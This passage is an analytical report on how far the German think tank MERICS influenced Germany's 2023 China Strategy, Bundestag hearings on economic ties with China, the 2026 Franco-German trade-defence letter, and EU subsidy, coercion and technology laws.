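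In the strategy, the government accused China of creating economic dependencies to gain political leverage, and it called China's relationship with Russia an immediate security concern. It kept the EU's description of China as a partner, competitor and systemic rival, and rejected decoupling. The main economic measures were stricter investment screening, tighter export controls, protection of critical infrastructure, and new sources of raw materials. Germany would also press for trade agreements with countries such as India, Indonesia and Australia. Companies that relied heavily on China would have to carry more of the financial risk themselves. To coordinate the policy, senior officials from the ministries would meet regularly, and the government would report on progress.

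The China Strategy names MERICS in its last chapter, on China expertise. The German Federal Government wrote that solid, current and independent knowledge of China was essential and that it was stepping up its own efforts to build it. It then described MERICS as "a European leader in its field" with a prominent role in spreading such knowledge. The passage names no other institute. But the strategy's next sentence, in which the government declares a major interest in "these institutes' existence" and independence, refers to think tanks and research institutes in general. The German text also uses the plural. The passage publicly recognises MERICS but does not promise it money.

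According to a caption in Table.Briefings' *What Germany's China strategy has in store for researchers* (2023), Baerbock's party wanted more funding for MERICS under the strategy. The Foreign Office began its annual grant to the institute in 2024. The best-documented link between MERICS and the strategy is thus the strategy's effect on the institute. The chapter's general theme could also have come from the research ministry, which told parliament in November 2022 that independent China expertise would be one of its main contributions.

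An opinion piece in Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, claimed that the German government "heavily relies" on MERICS and complained that the strategy named no other source of expertise. That complaint is fair for this passage, but the government's praise for MERICS does not show that it relied on the institute. The magazine's publisher also had an interest in making the strategy look like the work of a body under Chinese sanctions.

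### MERICS's own verdict

Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling of MERICS summed up the strategy as "ambitious language, ambiguous course". They thought the government had described the challenge from China clearly but had said too little about how it would respond. Leaked drafts had shown that officials considered requiring large companies with heavy exposure to China to disclose it and to undergo stress tests, which estimate how a company would cope with a crisis. In the final version, the government offered only to examine the options further and hold confidential talks with companies. Bartsch and Wessling also found nothing specific on Chinese suppliers in telecoms networks, screening German investment abroad, or regulating joint research.

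Bartsch and Wessling present these points as gaps in the strategy, not as demands MERICS had made, though they suggest what the institute would have liked to see. Huotari was more direct, telling his interviewer that the strategy was too long and detailed, set too few priorities and had too few resources because the government had ruled out any new demands on the budget. He liked its explanation of why China was a systemic rival. He was cautious about company disclosure, saying that most people wanted to avoid having a federal agency police it.

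The content test from the first section is therefore hard to apply. The strategy contains the kind of analysis that MERICS favours, but by 2023 many others favoured it too. The firmest measures under discussion were dropped before publication, so if MERICS pressed for them in private, it did not succeed.

Bartsch and Wessling also thought it unlikely that ministers would have decided the COSCO deal or the June talks differently if they had already adopted the strategy. By early 2025 it had achieved little. Baerbock reviewed its progress at MERICS that January, and in February Table.Briefings' *China strategy* (2025) called the government's 37-page answer to parliament about it disappointing.

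### Brussels, Russia and Washington

Asked whether the strategy would give the EU new impetus, Huotari replied that in recent years central impulses in China policy had instead come from Brussels. Bartsch and Wessling likewise wrote that the strategy "builds squarely" on the Commission's line of de-risking without decoupling. Lincoln Daily News' *Germany publishes new strategy on 'increasingly assertive' China* also described the proposals for reducing critical dependencies as in line with what the EU had already agreed.

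This view is particularly credible coming from MERICS, which would gain from saying that its advice to Berlin had been decisive. It needs qualifying, though, because Scholz seems to have said "de-risking" first. Brussels probably took the term from Berlin and built a programme around it, which Berlin then adopted. MERICS had an office in Brussels by then and could have influenced the programme there, but nothing in von der Leyen's speech suggests that it did.

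Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a more obvious cause. Germany had depended on Russian gas, and Baerbock said at the launch that the previous year had been a painful reminder of how vulnerable one-sided dependencies make a country. GPPi makes the same point and adds China's trade pressure on Lithuania and Australia. China had punished Lithuania for letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius, which also hurt companies elsewhere in Europe. German politicians did not need a think tank to learn of these events, though they may have wanted one to explain how similar the Chinese case was.

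American policy also mattered. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that the United States would try to keep as large a lead as possible in critical technologies, and Washington then pressed its allies to restrict exports. According to GPPi, German companies such as Zeiss and Trumpf came under increasing scrutiny because they supply key components for advanced chipmaking. Bartsch and Wessling's own list of reasons for the strategy includes American pressure, the worsening conditions for companies in China and the BDI's 2019 paper, but not think tanks.

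Röhr compared the 2023 strategy with a 14-page concept for East Asia that the Foreign Office published in 2002, eleven years before MERICS opened. The principles on human rights in Tibet and Xinjiang, a peaceful solution for Taiwan, China's responsibility for world peace, and coordination within the EU were the same or very similar in both. The large change was economic. In 2002 the Foreign Office hoped that German companies would help bring Western values to China, while in 2023 the government worried that they had become too dependent on China. Any influence MERICS had on the strategy should therefore be easiest to find in the economic sections, although pressure from the war, the Commission and the United States was also strongest there.

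### From Scholz to Merz

Before the federal election of February 2025, MERICS asked outside experts and one of its own associates what the next government should do about China. In *The next German government's China policy*, Benner, whose institute GPPi had worked with MERICS before, urged Germany to act much more firmly against a "China Shock 2.0", a wave of Chinese competition that he thought threatened the core of German industry. Jürgen Matthes of the German Economic Institute in Cologne wanted a government task force to identify truly critical imports, and defended EU duties on subsidised Chinese goods. The BDI's Wolfgang Niedermark advised keeping the existing strategy but investing more in Europe's competitiveness. Hanns Maull, the MERICS associate, considered de-risking "too general and too weak" for the security threat that China posed through its support for Russia.

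MERICS chose the collection's question and contributors but did not endorse a common programme, so the collection shows which views it thought the new government should hear rather than which policies it favoured. The new chancellor, the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, largely kept his predecessor's framework. The German Federal Government's *Stand des De-Riskings von China und des Ausbaus einer zukunftsfähigen Kooperation* (2026), an August reply to questions from the Left party, stated that the government was building on the 2023 strategy and on de-risking. The Left's questions had cited a MERICS commentary on China's new five-year plan, so the institute had readers beyond the governing parties.

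A sharper change followed on 5 October 2026, when Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wrote to von der Leyen asking for much stronger trade defence. *Niemiecki zwrot w polityce wobec Chin* (2026), by the Polish state-funded think tank OSW, describes the letter and the attached policy paper. Merz and Macron wanted the Commission to open more investigations without waiting for companies to complain, and to cover whole sectors instead of single products. They also proposed a way to restrict access to the EU market quickly if another country retaliated, and a tool to reduce excessive dependence on a single supplier. The policy paper did not name China but was plainly aimed at it. OSW called this a change of position for Berlin, which had blocked such protectionist measures for years. Under Scholz, Germany had tried to build a majority against EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

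Francesca Ghiretti, a former MERICS analyst, gives more detail in *EU China Policy Finally Gets a Franco-German Steering* (2026), published in Internationale Politik Quarterly. The paper named chemicals, plastics and plug-in hybrid cars as sectors under strain. The market restrictions would take effect unless a qualified majority of EU governments voted against them, so a few governments could not easily block them. Ghiretti compared the initiative to the 2017 letter in which Germany, France and Italy asked for investment screening. She argued that Brussels had been warning about dependence on China for at least three years without the backing of the two largest member states.

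Benner and Matthes had also called for firmer action on trade, so the letter fits the general direction of the advice MERICS published in early 2025. But none of the contributors proposed investigations of whole sectors or a rapid cut-off from the EU market, the most distinctive ideas in the Franco-German paper.

Industrial losses are a more convincing explanation for the timing. According to official figures cited in The Left's questions to the government, German exports to China fell by 9.7 percent in 2025, imports from China rose by 8.8 percent, and the trade deficit reached about €90 billion. Liboreiro (2026), in *Von der Leyen warned about China. Europe didn't listen. Will it now?*, attributed the Commission's new urgency to cheap Chinese imports, lost jobs and factory closures. In 2025, every EU member ran a trade deficit with China for the first time on record. China's restrictions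 on rare earth exports that year also showed how much damage it could do, although fear of further retaliation made some governments more hesitant.

Liboreiro's article, written four months before the letter, quotes one defence of the analysts. Fabian Zuleeg, head of the EPC, said that events had proved von der Leyen's 2023 diagnosis right. He was not a neutral judge, because his institute had co-hosted that speech. But he also said that governments had struggled to agree on a response and accept its costs, and that identifying the risks had never been the difficulty. MERICS had been publishing warnings about Chinese industrial policy since 2016. Its work may have helped officials understand why German factories were losing business, but ten years of similar warnings cannot by themselves explain why the German government changed its position in 2026.

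## What did MERICS contribute to Bundestag hearings and European Commission technology policy?

Bundestag committees have repeatedly invited MERICS's directors to give evidence, and since March 2026 the institute has had a seat on the parliament's expert commission on economic ties with China. But at the hearing with the fullest public record, the MERICS director's advice had little visible effect on what parliament or the government then did. A MERICS trade report of March 2020 argued for several steps that the EU later took, though the Commission had already started on most of them.

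### Invitations to testify

MERICS's directors received at least three invitations to speak as experts at Bundestag hearings. The parties choose these experts, so an invitation mainly shows that a party expects to hear something useful.

An undated Bundestag witness list, *Geladene Sachverständige* (invited experts), includes Frank Pieke along with people from the defence ministry, the federal cyber-security office, Deutsche Telekom and the BDI. The hearing was probably about the security of 5G networks and probably took place while Pieke ran MERICS, between August 2018 and 2020. In April 2021 the Bundestag passed an IT security law that allowed the government to exclude suppliers but did not ban Huawei. The security agencies, the network operators and the American government all had strong views on that question, so Pieke's invitation is not evidence that he affected the law.

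Mikko Huotari of MERICS was the first of seven experts named in the Bundestag's *Liste der einzuladenden Sachverständigen* (2020) for a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on China on 29 June 2020. Another witness came from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. In the institute's written evidence, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS)*, Giegerich and Nouwens (2020) argued that the share of sensitive deals in total trade mattered less than how Beijing links economic, technological and military goals. MERICS had published a similar argument three months earlier, but the committee would have received it from IISS even if Huotari had not attended.

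### The April 2024 hearing

In the last parliament the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed an expert commission to review economic relations with China that affect security. The Economic Affairs Committee questioned six experts about the proposal on 10 April 2024, allowing three minutes for each question and its answer. The Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 72. Sitzung* (2024), shows that Chancellor Scholz's Social Democrats invited Huotari.

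Huotari began by saying that most business with China was harmless, citing a Rhodium Group estimate of 85 percent. The government had promised in its 2023 strategy to analyse critical dependencies continuously, but he knew of no process or results that fully met this promise. He said ministries were adding staff and awareness had improved, but Germany still had no integrated way to find and deal with these dependencies.

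Tilman Kuban, a Christian Democrat, asked Huotari about the proposed commission. Huotari neither endorsed nor rejected it. He said the Bundestag needed its own capacity to analyse dependencies, and suggested that an approach less tied to one country might also work. He asked whether anyone in the room could say which 10, 12 or 15 strategic goods Germany had to secure and whether their supply had become safer. He also recommended technology foresight, meaning systematic study of where technology in China and other countries is heading, and closer cooperation between members working on European, economic and foreign policy.

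The other witnesses largely agreed with Huotari about capacity. Tim Rühlig, a China specialist at the European Commission who spoke in a personal capacity, endorsed his point and added that the United States had hired about 500 people to carry out its chip subsidy law. Rühlig's *Stellungnahme* (2024), the written statement that the committee had received eight days earlier, already recommended more resources for economic security. Thomas König of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) also thought the existing studies of dependence were piecemeal.

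They disagreed about the commission itself. Cora Jungbluth of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, whom the Christian Democrats had invited, thought it could organise the scattered research and perhaps get confidential access to company data. König considered it unnecessary and feared more bureaucracy. Friedolin Strack of the BDI warned against making companies disclose sensitive information, because both their European competitors and the Chinese could use it. Julian Hinz of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy was the least alarmed. He put China's share of German foreign trade at 8 to 10 percent and estimated that a sudden break between the West and a bloc around China and Russia would initially cut German output by about 5 percent. He called that a very severe recession but not a catastrophe.

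MERICS's research also reached the committee through two other witnesses, Strack and Jungbluth, who both cited a 2023 study that their organisations had written with MERICS and the German Economic Institute. It found that German investment in China posed little risk to the economy as a whole, partly because companies financed nearly all of it from profits they had made there. Half of the witnesses came from bodies that had produced this study together, so their agreement on this point is weaker evidence than it seems.

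The best sign of influence in the record comes from Kuban, who introduced his question by saying that MERICS had often complained that the Bundestag held too few fundamental debates about economic relations with China. So at least one supporter of the commission knew MERICS's criticism and thought it helped his case. But Kuban had also cited an American model, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and Huotari did not ask for such a body.

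Five weeks later the committee, in which Scholz's coalition had a majority, recommended rejecting the proposal, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Wirtschaftsausschusses* (2024).

Huotari had been much firmer on Chinese subsidies for electric cars, which the European Commission was then investigating. German carmakers were pressing the Chancellery to protect their interests in China. Huotari told members that the European process should come first and that Europe should not repeat the disunity it had shown over Chinese solar panels ten years earlier. The chancellor's party had invited Huotari, but Scholz's government still opposed tariffs on the cars.

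### A seat on the China commission

The Christian Democrats won the 2025 election and formed a government with the Social Democrats. That November the two parties proposed the commission again, in the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Kommission zur Überprüfung der sicherheitsrelevanten Wirtschaftsbeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und China* (2025). They described its main task in the same words as the earlier motion, which the Bundestag (2024) had quoted in its summary of the hearing. The commission would still deal only with China, although Huotari had suggested a broader approach.

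The change of government and events explain the reversal better than the testimony does. In a Reuters report, *Germany rethinks China policy as trade squeeze exposes vulnerabilities*, Martinez (2025) linked the decision to China's restrictions on rare earth exports.

MERICS has a seat on the commission. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim which also has a seat, lists MERICS among the institutions represented by the 13 members but does not name its representative. The commission first met on 19 March 2026. It can hold public hearings and order research, and it must present recommendations every year and report to the Economic Affairs Committee every six months. The Standard's version of the Reuters story, *Germany rethinks China policy as trade squeeze exposes vulnerabilities*, adds that the recommendations should be specific enough for the government to use in drafting laws. This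 gives MERICS a more direct way to influence legislation than a single hearing, though the BDI, the trade unions and several other institutes have the same access. A photo caption on the Bundestag's *Kommission zur Überprüfung der sicherheitsrelevanten Wirtschaftsbeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und China* (2026) page shows that Hinz, Jungbluth and Strack, three of the six witnesses from 2024, also became members.

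The commission delivered its first half-yearly report in autumn 2026. According to ZEW's *China-Kommission legt ersten Halbjahresbericht vor*, the experts found that Germany's economic security towards China had worsened since the commission began. *Bundestag-Expertenkommission warnt vor Chinas Zwangsmaßnahmen* (2026) reported in early October that they also called for sharper EU trade instruments against economic coercion. Merz and Macron sent their letter on trade defence within days of that report, but the timing is weak evidence of MERICS's influence. Officials may have known the experts' findings in advance, but a Franco-German policy paper takes more than a few days to negotiate, and MERICS was only one of thirteen voices on the commission.

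### The March 2020 trade report and later EU laws

The European Commission has supported MERICS's work, and the European Parliament's research service has written a briefing on one of its reports, but neither is evidence that officials acted on its advice. MERICS says on its *Services* page that its analysis helps to "significantly shape European debates about China". The selected examples of contract and funded work on that page involve the German economics ministry, the Finnish foreign ministry and the Ford Foundation, but no EU institution.

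The Finnish project is the most useful for a comparison with EU law. In *Managing Economic Cooperation and Competition with China*, Huotari, Weidenfeld and Arcesati (2020) argued that Beijing combined trade policy with subsidies, infrastructure lending, data rules and research, whereas the EU handled these subjects separately. They wanted the EU to coordinate these policies too, without copying China's methods or giving up its own liberal approach. They presented the work for discussion at a Brussels workshop in September 2019 and finished the report in October, when Finland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Officials could therefore have known its arguments well before MERICS published it in March 2020.

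| Subject | MERICS's position in the report | Stage in March 2020 | What the EU did later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign subsidies | Create new instruments against distortions that governments cause | In preparation since the Strategic Outlook of March 2019 | Commission proposal in May 2021; rules apply from July 2023 |
| Public procurement | Expected a stalled proposal, the International Procurement Instrument, to gain support | Proposal on the table since 2012 | Law in 2022 |
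| Economic coercion | Build "leverage" in general; no specific tool in the key findings | No Commission proposal | Proposal in December 2021; law in force from December 2023 |
| Export controls | Protect critical technologies in research cooperation; no mention of export controls in the key findings | Reform proposal on the table since 2016 | New regulation in 2021 |

The closest match between MERICS's proposals and EU policy is on subsidies. The Commission published its first detailed ideas in June 2020, three months after the MERICS report. But it had promised to look for gaps in EU law a year before the report, as Huotari and his co-authors acknowledged. The law also differs from their most distinctive proposal, which was for the EU to presume that government-driven behaviour by certain types of country was harmful, instead of relying only on case-by-case assessment. The law applies to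 subsidies from any country and generally requires the Commission to assess each case.

The EU's subsidy law is closer to MERICS's work on export credits. Huotari and colleagues complained that Chinese lenders were not bound by the limits on these credits that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had agreed. The law lists export financing outside those limits among the kinds of subsidy most likely to distort competition. However, the limits were already a standard benchmark in trade law, so the Commission's lawyers could easily have chosen them without reading MERICS. The MERICS complaint was also mainly about competition in Asia and Africa, while the law protects the EU's own market.

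American tariff threats and China's pressure on Lithuania explain the coercion law better than the report does. The law lets the EU respond to economic coercion with tariffs or other restrictions. The report's key findings contain nothing like it, although MERICS had more time to influence this law than the other three because it was the only one the Commission had not begun to prepare.

In some places, MERICS clearly borrowed from the Commission. When Huotari and his co-authors asked for fairer access to Chinese research, they quoted the Commission's call, in the Strategic Outlook, for clear rules on the results of EU-funded projects. MERICS and the Commission may therefore agree on this subject only because MERICS read the Commission's papers.

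### AI and semiconductors

The 2020 report treated AI mainly as a problem of research cooperation. Of 20 recent research projects and partnerships that large European companies had started in China, it marked five as involving AI, including Siemens's first AI laboratory outside Germany. MERICS thought such cooperation could be very valuable and did not want Europe to end it. But it advised public and private funders to be more selective in fields where China already excelled, such as AI and quantum technology, and to check whether a project might help the Chinese armed forces or the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

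The EU published its Economic Security Strategy in June 2023. In October the Commission followed it with a list of ten critical technologies and asked member states to assess four of them first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It chose these four partly because of the risks of military use of civilian technology and of human rights abuses. MERICS had named both risks in 2020, but the American government and many other analysts had also been warning about them for years, so it is unclear whether the officials who drew up the list used MERICS's work.

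Neither document formally targeted China, and the Commission preferred rules that applied to every country. The Commission had already adopted the less country-specific approach that Huotari suggested to the Bundestag in April 2024.

The case for influence is stronger in research security, meaning the protection of universities and laboratories against unwanted transfers of knowledge. In 2020, MERICS complained that Europe had no common framework for managing the risks of research cooperation with China, and that several Commission departments shared the responsibility. In January 2024, the European Commission's *Die wirtschaftliche Sicherheit in Europa vorantreiben* (2024) introduced five initiatives on economic security, including a proposal for common guidance on research security. MERICS's warning concerned the same gap and came early enough to have influenced the proposal, but it was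 general, and the Commission had already shown interest in the subject in 2019.

MERICS gave less detailed advice on semiconductors. The 2020 report charted Beijing's targets for raising Chinese companies' share of the market in chip design and packaging. It also predicted that American export controls would lead China to invest more in European high-tech companies and seek more of their technology. At the 2024 hearing, Rühlig rather than Huotari gave the detailed advice on chips. He said that the EU's chip subsidies went largely to factories for the newest chips, which would reduce dependence on Taiwan. But Europe depended heavily on China for chip assembly and packaging, and German carmakers mostly needed older types of chips.

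MERICS has a clearer client for its technology work in Berlin, where the economics ministry commissioned a study of how China was extending its digital platforms into manufacturing. In a paper that the Bundestag published in early 2025, the federal government also named MERICS's China technology radar among the projects it supported to build German knowledge of China. The radar is close to the technology foresight that Huotari had recommended to parliament a year earlier, although the funding may have begun before he spoke. The government did want MERICS's analysis and paid for it, but that does not show that the analysis changed German policy on AI or chips.
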